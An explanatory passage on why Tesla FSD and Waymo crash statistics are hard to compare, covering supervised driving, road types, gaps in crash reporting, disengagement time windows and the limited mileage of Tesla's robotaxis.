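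Figures for FSD (Supervised) measure the car and its driver together, so they may depend on whether the driver is attentive enough to prevent a crash that the software would have caused. Owners can also use FSD on motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's safety data comes only from urban roads that the company had already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

The companies' crash records also differ in completeness. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic reporting may receive no data if a crash destroys the car's communication system, so the company's statistics may miss some of the worst crashes. NHTSA also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have caused under-reporting of the crashes the agency is investigating.

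The time window used to count crashes can also change the totals. The lawmakers asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's use of a five-second disengagement window. NHTSA's request covers any crash in which FSD was active at some point in the 15 seconds before impact. It would therefore include a crash in which the driver took control 10 seconds before impact, while a five-second window would exclude it.

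Tesla's driverless robotaxis would allow a fairer comparison, but by August 2026 they had driven 380,000 miles, which was too little. At the human crash rates in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about 0.6 crashes with an airbag deployment and 0.08 with a serious injury over that distance. An average human driver would have a better than even chance of driving that far without an airbag crash, so even a record with no crashes would not have shown that Tesla's robotaxis were safer than people, let alone as safe as Waymo's.
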